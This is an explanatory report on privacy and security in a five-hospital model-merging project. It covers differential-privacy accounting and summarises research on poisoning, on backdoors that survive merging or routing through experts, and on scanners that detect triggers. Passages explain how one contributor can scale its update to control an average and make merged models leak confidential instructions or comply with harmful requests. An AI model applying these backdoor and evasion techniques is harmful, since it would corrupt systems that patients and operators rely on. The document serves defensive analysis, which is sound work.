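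### A limit on what anyone can conclude

A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much the probabilities can differ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions. If δ is 0, the guarantee is called "pure".

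Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's discharge note was in Hospital E's training data. Under pure differential privacy, studying the model can multiply the odds that it was by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 2.718:1, a probability of about 73%.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
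| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power they have. It also holds for every record, including the most unusual, and not just on average, so it covers the few patients who might otherwise be badly exposed. But at ε = 8, the guarantee alone rules out very little.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance on such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The draft it replaced (Near and Darais, 2023) describes ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values up to 20, and the draft warns that values towards the upper end don't always provide meaningful privacy.

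Setting δ too high can also undermine the guarantee. Researchers often set it to 1 divided by the number of records, which for Hospital E's 50,000 notes is 0.00002. A program that published each note in full with that probability would satisfy the definition, and it would publish one note on average. Real training programs don't behave like this, but the example shows why δ should be far smaller than 1 divided by the number of records.

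Conclusions drawn from facts about a whole group, such as how many patients with the woman's disease abandon treatment, barely depend on her note. Near and Darais state that differential privacy does not prevent such inferences. Preventing them would require keeping the model from learning anything about the disease.

### Clipping and noise during training

The usual method is a modified form of ordinary training called DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. At each step, the program:

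1. picks a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one;
2. shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, keeping its direction (this is called clipping);
3. adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a chosen multiple of C;
4. divides by the batch size and adjusts the weights as usual.

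In a model with two weights and a limit of C = 1, suppose an ordinary note has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The woman's unusual note has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). The two clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 1.2). If the noise happens to be −0.4 and +0.7, the program uses (0.5, 1.9). Nobody can tell from this result whether the woman's note or the noise moved the sum.

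Every step uses up some of the privacy budget. The simplest way to find the total is to add the values of ε, so ten analyses at 0.1 each come to 1. For thousands of training steps, this sum greatly overstates the privacy loss. Developers therefore use an accounting program that tracks the combined effect of the noise more precisely and accounts for each step using only a random batch of the data.

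### Protecting a note, a patient or a hospital

Differential privacy protects one record at a time. If each note counts as a record, a patient with four notes has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. At ε = 1 per note, the limit for all four is 4, which allows an attacker up to 98.2% certainty instead of 73%. Hospital E can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record and clipping their combined gradient.

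A guarantee for each patient may also fail to protect text repeated across many patients' notes. If a doctor's private telephone number appears in 400 patients' notes, removing any one patient still leaves it in the notes of the other 399, and the model may memorise the number without violating the guarantee. The protection a patient receives also doesn't cover details about her in her relatives' notes.

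Contributor-level protection treats an entire hospital's data as one record. It would hide whether Hospital E took part at all, and would cover the group properties that E considers confidential. With five contributors, however, it is very costly. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the standard formula for the noise:

standard deviation = largest possible effect of one record × √(2 × ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε

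For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is about 4.8 times the largest effect one contribution can have. In an average of n contributions, each clipped to length C, one contribution can shift the result by at most C/n. The table applies the formula to a single release of a model with a million weights, where the total length of the noise is about 1,000 times its standard deviation in one weight.

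| What the guarantee protects | Noise in each weight | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One of 5 hospitals | 0.97 × C | 970 × C |
| One of 50,000 notes at Hospital E | 0.0001 × C | 0.1 × C |
| One of 100,000 phones | 0.00005 × C | 0.05 × C |

The protected average can't be longer than C. With five hospitals, the noise would be nearly a thousand times longer than the signal, whereas for notes or phones it would be much shorter. Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, would help, but not enough to make up a difference that large.

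Better engineering cannot fully solve this, because a strong contributor-level guarantee conflicts with the reason for collaborating. Suppose the merged model learns to recognise Hospital E's rare disease in 90% of training runs that include E. With pure ε = 1 at contributor level, it would also have to do so in at least 73% of runs without E. But the other hospitals cannot teach the model about this disease, which is why E joined. Five hospitals can realistically use differential privacy to protect their patients, but they will probably have to protect institutional secrets by contract or by leaving them out of training.

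### Why the guarantee survives merging

If Hospital E trains its model with differential privacy before handing it over, nothing that others do with the model can weaken the guarantee. They can average it, subtract it from another merge, or combine it with a malicious contributor's model designed to draw out personal details. None of these operations uses E's notes again, so none can reveal more about them than the released model already does. This property, called post-processing, also makes subtraction attacks on repeated merges much less worrying, since they can recover only a model that was already differentially private.

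*When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to one-shot merging. If no record appears in more than one dataset, releasing all the separately trained models has an ε equal to the largest of their individual values, not their sum. A patient treated only at Hospital E keeps the protection E chose, even if another hospital used no noise.

A patient treated at both A and E is less protected, because both models were trained on her data. If each hospital used ε = 1, her total is 2, and an attacker who started from even odds could reach 88% certainty. If all five hospitals had treated her, the total would be 5 and the certainty 99.3%. The values of δ also add up. Hospitals that share patients therefore need to agree on a privacy budget per patient, which is difficult if they cannot compare patient lists. A cautious group could assume that any patient might appear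 at all five.

Privacy loss accumulates in the same way during federated averaging, because every round reuses the same patients' notes. The privacy accounting must therefore cover the entire project.

Merging models trained on the same data can also weaken privacy. Suppose Hospital E trains two models on the same notes, each with independent noise of variance 1, and publishes only their average. The noise in the average has a variance of one half, so the average can reveal more than either model alone. In *Differentially Private Model Merging*, Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) show how to calculate the guarantee for a merged model from the details of how each model was trained. They also prove that if only the two models' values of ε are known, a merging rule that must meet a target between the two models' guarantees can make almost no use of the less private model.

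### Where to add the noise

The hospitals can add noise in three places. Suppose they need noise of variance 1 in the sum of their contributions.

| Arrangement | Who sees contributions without noise | Variance in the sum | Left after two colluding hospitals subtract their own noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital adds the full noise | Nobody else | 5 | 3 |
| A trusted aggregator adds it once | The aggregator | 1 | 1 |
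| Each hospital adds one fifth, under secure aggregation | Nobody else | 1 | 3/5 |

The first arrangement requires the least trust. Hospital E's contribution is private before it leaves the hospital, so E need not rely on the health agency or the other hospitals. However, the total is noisier, because the standard deviation of the combined noise is about 2.2 times the level needed to protect the sum.

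In the second arrangement, the total has only the necessary noise, but the agency reads every contribution before adding it. The hospitals must trust the agency to keep their contributions secret and to add the noise. The agency must also keep the noise secret, because anyone who learned its value could subtract it from the total.

The third arrangement combines the advantages of the other two. The variances of independent noise add, so five contributions that each carry noise with a variance of one fifth give a sum whose noise has a variance of 1. Each contribution has too little noise to be safe if exposed, but the agency sees only the sum. Elkordy and colleagues note that secure aggregation can reduce the noise needed for a given level of privacy in this way.

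However, each hospital knows its own share of the noise. If A and B collude, they can subtract their shares and leave a variance of 3/5. The standard deviation falls to 77% of its intended value, and by the formula above, an ε of 0.5 rises to about 0.65. A hospital that drops out or omits its share, by mistake or on purpose, also reduces the noise. The hospitals can prepare for two colluders by each adding one third of the full variance instead of one fifth. The three honest hospitals then supply the full variance, and the total is 5/3 if all five add their shares. To withstand four colluders, every hospital would have to add the full noise, as in the first arrangement.

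Elkordy and colleagues also suggest counting the natural variation in other contributors' updates as part of the noise. This is risky with five hospitals because colluders know their own updates, and because the analysis measures average leakage, which can be low even when a patient is highly exposed.

Shared noise is also unsuitable for protecting patients when hospitals take many training steps between merges. Clipping limits how far the woman's note can move the weights in one step, but that movement changes the starting point of every later step, so her effect on the final update has no simple limit. In one-shot merging, or with long local training, each hospital must therefore add noise at every step. Shared noise works when each round is a single step, or for contributor-level protection, where the hospitals clip the whole update.

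### The cost in accuracy

How much performance a model loses to patient-level protection varies widely. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of medical models published up to March 2025. They found that differential privacy could preserve performance on well-structured imaging tasks, but that strict settings often reduced it severely, particularly with complex or underrepresented kinds of data. Free-text notes on a rare disease seem closer to those kinds of data, so Hospital E should not expect results as good as those on the imaging tasks.

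Merging can make the loss larger. Liu and colleagues privately trained eight image classifiers, each for a different task, and merged them with several methods. They did the same with eight language tasks. These are the average accuracy scores after merging with TIES:

| ε | Images, standard private training | Images, training adapted for merging | Language, standard private training | Language, training adapted for merging |
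|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 | 52.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 58.6 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 76.3 | 77.8 |

At ε = 4, the separate private models averaged 79.7 on images and 80.6 on language. Part of the drop after merging would occur without any noise, but these results include no non-private merge to show how much. As a rough comparison, eight image models merged by Ilharco and colleagues without privacy kept 91.2% of their original accuracy, while the private models kept about 68% with the same merging method. The training and model sizes may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the noise makes merging itself harder.

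Liu and colleagues offer two reasons. Noisy training tends to produce a model whose error rises sharply when its weights change slightly, and merging changes every weight. Noisy training also moves the models further from their shared starting point, which increases the conflicts between them. Their adapted training method addresses both problems. At each step, it looks for nearby weights with higher error and trains the model to reduce the error there, and it gently pulls the model back towards the starting weights. The pull uses no private data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

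Merging five hospitals' models trained for one shared task may lose less than merging eight models trained for eight unrelated tasks. Hospital E's model would still be harder to merge than the others because its notes are unusual.

### Private training of experts

Nobody averages the weights in a model assembled from experts, so this merging loss may matter less there. But private training has other difficulties in such models, which Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues (2026) studied in *RAPTOR*, using mixture-of-experts language models trained on a single dataset. Standard private training clips the gradient for the whole model at once, so large gradients in the shared layers can shrink an expert's share. An expert also receives the same noise whether it learns from many records or very few.

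The method assigns each record to a single expert and trains only that expert on it. Each expert has its own clipping limit. Since a record affects only one expert in the trained layer, updating all the experts weakens the privacy guarantee no more than updating one. Separate hospitals can keep their own guarantees for the same reason. The number of records assigned to an expert is also private, so the program divides by a fixed number instead of by that count, and adds noise even to experts that received no records in that step.

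The table gives accuracy on four language tasks with Switch, an open model with eight experts per layer.

| Task | Without privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 94.7% | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.6% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 91.2% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 91.3% | 85.9% | 84.1% |

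At ε = 1, accuracy fell by less than two points on the easiest task and by between seven and just over eight points on the others. Treating the model as one block gave lower accuracy in every case.

FlexOlmo (Shi et al.) gives each institution its own expert and lets each data owner decide whether to train it with differential privacy. The owner also derives its router embedding from the private documents, and it selects public documents for the optional tuning step with a classifier trained partly on its private collection. If Hospital E adds noise only while training its expert, the guarantee does not cover the embedding or the selected documents it also hands over, even though both depend on patients' notes.

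### Who bears the loss

Small groups of patients are likely to lose the most accuracy. If 500 notes in a batch describe a common illness, their clipped gradients can move the weights by up to 500 × C. Two notes on a rare disease can move them by at most 2 × C, and the noise is the same. Clipping also shortens long gradients most, and these tend to come from records the model predicts poorly.

Since unusual records are often also the most exposed, the patients who most need protection may benefit least from the resulting model. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the losses from private training fall more heavily on some demographic groups, with the pattern depending on the data and the task. Most of the studies in their review did not examine this. Overall accuracy could look acceptable even if the model had become useless for Hospital E's patients, so the hospitals should measure accuracy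 separately for small groups before choosing ε.

### Checking a privacy claim

Differential privacy cannot support a promise that re-identification will be impossible, such as the one a software vendor makes in an example from NIST. A meaningful claim includes ε, δ and the definition of one record. Two hospitals that both report ε = 2 may offer very different protection if one treats each note as a record and the other treats each patient as a record. The claim should also specify who could see data before the noise was added, and whether ε covers one round or the entire project.

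The guarantee also depends on correct software. Near and Darais say that differential privacy, like cryptography, is easy to implement incorrectly, and they advise using existing libraries. They add that a breach of the raw data makes any guarantee worthless.

An audit can catch some errors by attacking the finished model. If an attack correctly identifies a share T of training records while wrongly accusing a share F of other records, the definition implies

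T ≤ e^ε × F + δ

Dm and colleagues ran a membership attack on models trained for the question-and-passage task, allowing it to misclassify 0.1% of unused records as training data. The middle column below is calculated from the definition of differential privacy, ignoring the tiny δ.

| Claimed ε | Training records the guarantee would let an attack find | Training records the attack found |
|---|---|---|
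| 1 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.28% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.58% |
| No privacy | 100% | 3.00% |

At ε = 8, the formal guarantee allows almost complete exposure, but the attack found fewer than one training record in 150. This is only limited evidence that loose settings are safe, because a stronger attack, or one that tampers with the starting model, might find far more. The figures are also uncertain because each comes from a single run with 10,000 training records and 10,000 others. At ε = 1, the attack correctly identified only about 15 training records and wrongly flagged ten others.

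An audit can disprove a claimed privacy guarantee but cannot confirm it. If the attack had found 2% of the training records in a model with a claimed ε of 1, the hospitals would have strong grounds to suspect a faulty program. Finding 0.15% is consistent with the claim, but also with a much weaker guarantee and a poor attack.

A correct privacy guarantee does not make a contribution sound. Hospital E could apply differential privacy correctly while training on notes it had accidentally mislabelled, which would protect the patients but leave the labels wrong. A malicious contributor can skip the clipping and noise, and the finished weights alone would not prove that it had. Clipping whole contributions can limit the damage such a contributor does, but only if someone enforces the limit.

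## How a poisoned contribution changes the merged model

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data or through contributed parameters. The amount of harm depends on the attacker's goal, what the attacker can alter, and how the hospitals combine their models.

### What an attacker can corrupt

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the merged model worse overall. The model would then overlook patients who need early follow-up, whatever their notes contained. The hospitals would probably notice, because the model would do badly on any reasonable test.

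A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally unless the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, a model might flag the right patients for follow-up but always advise against it when a note names a certain clinic. Tests on notes that don't mention the clinic would give normal results. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which here means how often an input containing the trigger produces the intended wrong answer.

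An attacker can also weaken the merged model's safeguards for everyone, without any trigger. The model might become more likely to answer dangerous requests, for example, or to follow instructions hidden in a document it reads.

An attacker who can alter only Hospital E's notes is limited to what E's normal training would produce from the altered notes, while one who controls what E sends can replace its contribution with any numbers. Corrupting parameters is therefore more powerful, but corrupting data needs less access and can happen without the hospital's knowledge. For example, a contractor who labels E's notes could plant false ones even if E's managers and technicians are all honest.

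### Tampered data at an honest hospital

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few planted documents lose their effect among hundreds of thousands of genuine ones. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

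The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, however many clean steps come in between.

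The same pattern held for fine-tuning, which is what the five hospitals do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and refuse otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. If this holds for clinical notes, Hospital A, with 400,000 notes, is hardly better protected than Hospital E, with 50,000, against the same number of planted notes. The figure of 250 comes from training from scratch and may not apply to fine-tuning.

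Souly and colleagues used simple backdoors and did not test whether those planted during initial training survive the later training that developers use to make a model safe. In one experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at least 1,700 further steps on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that had worked almost perfectly. They also trained each model as a whole and merged nothing, so the results describe what Hospital E would send to the health agency but do not show what the agency's merge would do to it.

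### Why averaging both weakens and admits an attack

Suppose five hospitals each submit a change to one weight, and the agency takes a plain average. Four honest hospitals submit 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The fifth wants to move the merged weight by −1. If it submits −1, the five changes sum to 3.0 and the average is 0.6. Averaging has weakened the attack, and the weight still moves in the direction the honest hospitals wanted.

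But the fifth hospital can work backwards. An average of −1 requires a sum of −5, and the others contribute 4.0, so it submits −9:

(1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 − 9) / 5 = −1

A plain average puts no limit on how far one contributor can move the result. To produce a chosen average, an attacker multiplies it by the number of contributors, subtracts the sum of the other contributions, and submits the result. The attacker doesn't need to know that sum exactly. Suppose there are five contributors, the target average is −1, and the other four contributions sum to 4.0. If the attacker guesses 4.4, it submits −9.4 and gets −1.08, because averaging divides the 0.4 error by five.

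Weighting contributions by the number of notes means a small hospital must submit a larger change to poison the merged model, but only if the reported counts are true. If hospitals A to E send these changes in that order, E's weight is 0.05 and it would have to submit a change of about −39. If E falsely claimed 950,000 notes, as many as the other four hospitals have in total, its weight would rise to one half and a change of about −3 would be enough.

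A submission of −9 would stand out among values near 1, but secure aggregation hides the individual submissions. The agency receives only their sum, −5, which is the same sum it would receive if five hospitals each submitted −1.

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on federated averaging. One malicious participant scaled up its update in a single round, and the joint model immediately acquired the backdoor.

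An honest hospital with tampered data doesn't scale up its contribution, but repeated rounds of training and merging can have a similar effect. Suppose a single number measures the strength of a backdoor, and the merged model misbehaves once that number exceeds 4. Suppose also that Hospital E's training on its tampered notes always restores the strength to 10, and that the other hospitals' training doesn't affect it. If the merged model is an equal average of five hospitals' models, its backdoor strength is 2 after the first round. In the second round, E's training raises the strength from 2 to 10, and averaging keeps a fifth of that increase, which brings the merged model to 3.6. It reaches 4.9 after the third round, which is above the threshold, and 8.3 after the eighth.

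A single merge would have left the backdoor's strength at 2. In practice, the other hospitals' clean training between rounds might weaken the backdoor, as further clean training did in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and its strength might settle at a lower level. The example shows only that a backdoor diluted in one round may not stay diluted over a whole project.

### Ordinary backdoors mostly fade in a single merge

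In one-shot merging, the attacker has one attempt and may not know the coefficients. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) examines how these limits affect backdoors. Its attacker contributes one model and knows nothing about the other contributors' tasks, the merging method or the coefficients. The paper considers a model downloaded from a public platform and companies that share models trained on their private data. The second situation closely resembles the five hospitals' project.

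The tests used CLIP, a model that links images and text, to classify images. In the main experiments, the researchers merged six models trained for different tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, cars and pets. They tried task arithmetic, TIES and three methods that set the coefficients in more elaborate ways. The first four rows of the table show backdoor attacks that other researchers had designed for single models.

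| Attack | Success rate in the malicious model alone | Success rate after merging, across five methods |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.2–5.0% |
| LabelConsistent | 89.5% | 0.02–0.7% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 1.6–8.4% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 5.4–28.3% |
| BadMerging | 100% | 96.7–99.5% |

The ordinary backdoors faded because merging multiplies each task vector by a coefficient well below 1, typically 0.3 in task arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues lowered the malicious model's coefficient and tracked the network's internal representations of pictures with the trigger. At 1, these representations all lay close together, in the region of the attacker's chosen class. As the coefficient fell, each one moved gradually back towards the region for the picture's real content, and at low values the model classified most of the pictures as if the trigger were not there.

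If this carries over to clinical language models, one-shot merging gives the hospitals some protection against tampered data at an honest hospital. Hospital E would contribute an ordinary backdoor, since whoever planted the false notes had no control over its training. The protection would disappear if the same tampered material reached several hospitals, for instance through a shared supplier. If three of the five models had the same backdoor, merging would combine their effects instead of diluting the effect of a single model.

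### Backdoors designed to survive merging

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own attack, which they designed to work across the whole range of possible coefficients. Its success rate stayed above 96% where the ordinary attacks failed. Merging more models lowered the rate only slightly, from 100% with two models to 92.5% with eight, and using a larger version of CLIP lowered it by about eight to ten points.

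A poisoned contribution can also corrupt a task that another contributor's model was trained for. In one test, the attacker supplied a model for recognising everyday objects and animals, while an honest contributor supplied the model for traffic signs. The merged model then classified other signs as stop signs when a small trigger covered 1.5% of the picture. Across five such targets and five merging methods, the success rate ranged from 89.2% to almost 100%. The attacker needed only the name of the target class and five example pictures of it. Accuracy on normal pictures changed by no more than a few tenths of a point. A malicious contributor who supplies a minor part of a merged model can therefore control its output on a more important task without noticeably reducing its normal accuracy.

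*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from CLIP, which chooses from a list of labels, to language models, which read and write text as the hospitals' model does. The attacker uploads one model to a public platform and knows which base model the victim uses, but not the other models, the merging method or its settings. The paper tested the attack on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B with four merging methods: task arithmetic, Model Breadcrumbs, DARE and DELLA. The last three drop some of the weight changes before combining the rest.

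The default experiment used a merge of three models, one trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, one whether a passage answers a question, and one whether a tweet contains hate speech. The attacker's backdoor made the merged model give a fixed one-word answer whenever a rare word appeared in the input. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded in 91.8–100% of cases, depending on the merging method and the task. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% before merging to 0% afterwards. Compared with a merge of only honest models, accuracy stayed within about 1.5 percentage points on the honest contributors' two tasks and was about three points lower on the attacker's own task.

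Yuan and colleagues also varied the malicious model's share of the merge. The backdoor rarely worked at very low shares but still had a high success rate at 0.2, which is each hospital's share when five are averaged equally. If the coefficients were proportional to each hospital's number of notes, Hospital E's share would be only 0.05, which might be too small for the backdoor to work, while Hospital A's would be 0.4.

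### Other kinds of harm that survive

*RogueMerge* (2026) covers more than backdoors. Its attacker also uploads a single model without knowing how the victim will merge it. The researchers built more than 170 merged language models, mostly from Llama-3-8B, using the four methods from *Merge Hijacking* plus TIES and AIM, which adjusts the merge according to the models' internal activity. The default merge combined four models, one each for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. For tests of dangerous requests, they added a fifth model trained for safety, to make the attack harder.

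The experiments measured four kinds of harm. The table gives average success rates over four of the merging methods. "Similar inputs" resemble those the attacker had prepared for, and "different inputs" come from other sources or tasks.

| What the attacker wants from the merged model | Honest merge, similar inputs | Malicious merge, similar inputs | Honest merge, different inputs | Malicious merge, different inputs |
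|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a chosen answer when a trigger appears | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Obey instructions inserted into its input | 29.5% | 48.3% | 34.6% | 47.3% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 2% | 77.3% | 27% | 68.3% |
| Reveal its operator's confidential instructions | 7.8% | 78% | 8% | 78.9% |

The second row shows the smallest change, partly because an honest merge already followed inserted instructions about a third of the time. The researchers also note that an attack in this row succeeds only if the model carries out the inserted task correctly, which Llama-3-8B often could not do. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a more capable model, the success rate rose to about 57%, compared with 34–44% for an honest merge.

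The figures in this row are modest but may still matter for the five hospitals, because clinical notes contain text from many people, including referral letters and messages from patients. If the merged model is more likely to follow instructions in a note, anyone who can add text to a patient's file could influence its output, even with no connection to the hospital that supplied the malicious model.

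The attack often worked even when the merge differed somewhat from what the attacker had assumed. When the honest contributors had started from a different version of the base model, the backdoor worked in 84.3% of cases, down from 99.3%. Merging five models instead of three lowered compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 63.8%. The researchers tested coefficients for the malicious model only between 0.25 and 0.4, which they call the common range. Averaging models from five hospitals equally would give each a coefficient of 0.2, just below that range.

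Checking for poor performance would not have exposed the malicious contribution either. With task arithmetic, merged models that included it scored 128–133% of the base model's performance on the merged tasks, while the merge of only honest models scored 123%. The attacker had trained its model to combine well with others, which the researchers believe also improved its ordinary performance. A hospital that chose contributions by how much they raised the merged model's score would therefore have preferred the malicious one.

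### Conflicting results on persistence

The two studies of language models disagree on whether Yuan and colleagues' backdoor survives merging. Yuan and colleagues report success rates above 90%, but *RogueMerge* reports that the same attack worked before merging and in 0% of cases afterwards. *RogueMerge* argues that the attack fails because small changes to the weights add up over a longer generated answer. Differences between the tests could also explain part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues merged three models for short classification tasks and counted a single word as success, while the later test merged four models for broader tasks and required an exact web address.

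In another re-test, Yuan and colleagues found that the backdoor from LoBAM, an earlier attack on image models, almost vanished after merging at one strength setting but worked every time at a higher one. At the higher setting, the malicious model scored 0% on its advertised task, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected it. Yuan and colleagues also found that Zhang and colleagues' attack had no effect on language models.

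In each of these papers, the new attack does very well and earlier attacks do badly. This is partly real progress, but it may also reflect tuning, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than a rival's. The papers provide good evidence that a single contribution can carry a backdoor through a merge, but much weaker evidence of how often a given attack would succeed under conditions its designers had not tried. The failures are also not good evidence that merging removes backdoors, since several of the failed attacks succeeded under other settings.

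Most of these experiments merged models for different tasks, whereas the five hospitals all train for the same one. The honest hospitals' models would have learned the correct response to notes much like those the attacker targets, so they might counteract a backdoor more strongly than models trained on unrelated tasks would. These results don't establish how much difference that makes.

### Risks from a contributed expert

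An assembled model such as FlexOlmo keeps each expert's weights intact, so it mostly lacks the dilution that weakened ordinary backdoors in merged models. Tampered notes at an honest Hospital E could therefore do more harm than in one-shot merging, at least on text that E's expert handles.

Hospital E also supplies the router embedding for its expert, so it partly controls when the merged model uses that expert. A malicious hospital could supply an embedding that routes ordinary notes from other hospitals to its expert, which would then influence the model's output for patients it was never meant to serve. Or the embedding could favour text containing a trigger, so that the harmful expert stays mostly inactive until the trigger appears, which makes it harder to notice in normal use.

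These risks are inferences from the design. The closest experiment is in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which routed inputs containing a trigger through selected experts in three mixture-of-experts models: Switch Transformer, QwenMoE and DeepSeekMoE. The paper reports attack success rates of up to 100%. On a news-classification task, the backdoor still worked in 94% of cases after the researchers applied defences, and the model classified 87% of normal articles correctly.

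This confirms that routing can carry a backdoor, but the attacker in that study could fine-tune the entire model and observe how every expert responded during training. Hospital E would control only its own expert and embedding, and its expert's score for each token would have to compete with the other experts' scores. The published rates therefore don't show what an independently contributed expert could achieve.

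A corrupted expert is easy to remove once someone has identified it. After one-shot merging, the agency can repeat the merge without E's model if it still has the separate contributions. After federated averaging, subtracting E's corrupted updates would not restore the model the other hospitals would have built without E, because they have trained for many rounds on top of those updates.

### How realistic the threat is

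Two of the three studies of one-shot merging assume that a victim downloads a stranger's model from a public platform. The five hospitals know one another and have signed a contract, which makes a malicious hospital much less likely than a malicious anonymous upload. Vetting partners protects less against a disgruntled employee or an intruder in a hospital's network, and hardly at all against tampered data that the hospital trusts.

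An insider would also know more than the attackers in these experiments did. All contributors have the shared starting model and know the common task. If they agree on the coefficients before merging, a malicious contributor knows those too. In federated averaging, it also receives the merged model after every round, so it can check whether its backdoor works and adjust its next update. Zhang and colleagues consider backdoors easier to plant in federated learning than in one-shot merging, because a federated attacker knows the task and has access to the honest participants' gradients.

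To benefit from a backdoor, an attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input. If the trigger is a meaningless rare word, the attacker needs someone who can write in patients' notes. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as the name of a drug or a clinic, requires no further action and could affect every patient whose notes mention it. However, the hospitals' own test notes may also contain a natural trigger and reveal the backdoor.

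All the attacks described here were experiments by researchers who built the malicious models and, in most cases, the honest ones too. Yuan and colleagues came closest to real conditions when they merged their malicious model with published ones, including a mathematics model from the chipmaker Nvidia, and found that the backdoor still worked. None of the experiments involved a working federation of institutions, so they show what one contributor could do but not how often anyone has tried. Incident reports would not reliably show this either, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged, and a hospital that did discover one might not be able to tell a deliberate attack from bad data. If the federation used secure aggregation, it would also have no record of individual contributions with which to trace the source.

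## What testing can establish before and after merging

A merged model may be unsafe even if every hospital's model passes its tests. Inferring safety from those tests assumes that they would find hidden behaviour in a contribution, and that whatever is true of each contribution remains true after merging. Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support the first assumption and contradict the second.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

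An accuracy test runs a model on a sample of ordinary cases and counts the errors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that hires a dishonest supplier to train its loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier on its own data, but spot checks miss wrong decisions on rare inputs, which the supplier can choose.

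Suppose a trigger occurs in one clinical note in 100,000. A test on 10,000 notes has about a 10% chance of including it, and one extra error would lower the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If a model makes no errors on 299 randomly chosen notes, the hospitals can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% on notes drawn the same way, but not on notes chosen by an attacker.

Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, mostly used a small language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Testing them all at a thousand phrases a second would take more than 3,700 years. Practical methods therefore use signs to narrow the search.

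### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that relies on memorisation. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, so a model may output its own trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
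2. It picks out pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, it found a working trigger in five of six models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

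Two other recent scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse in the same tests. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the Microsoft scanner detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT works only on backdoors with a fixed output, and ICLScan can only look for misbehaviour specified in advance.

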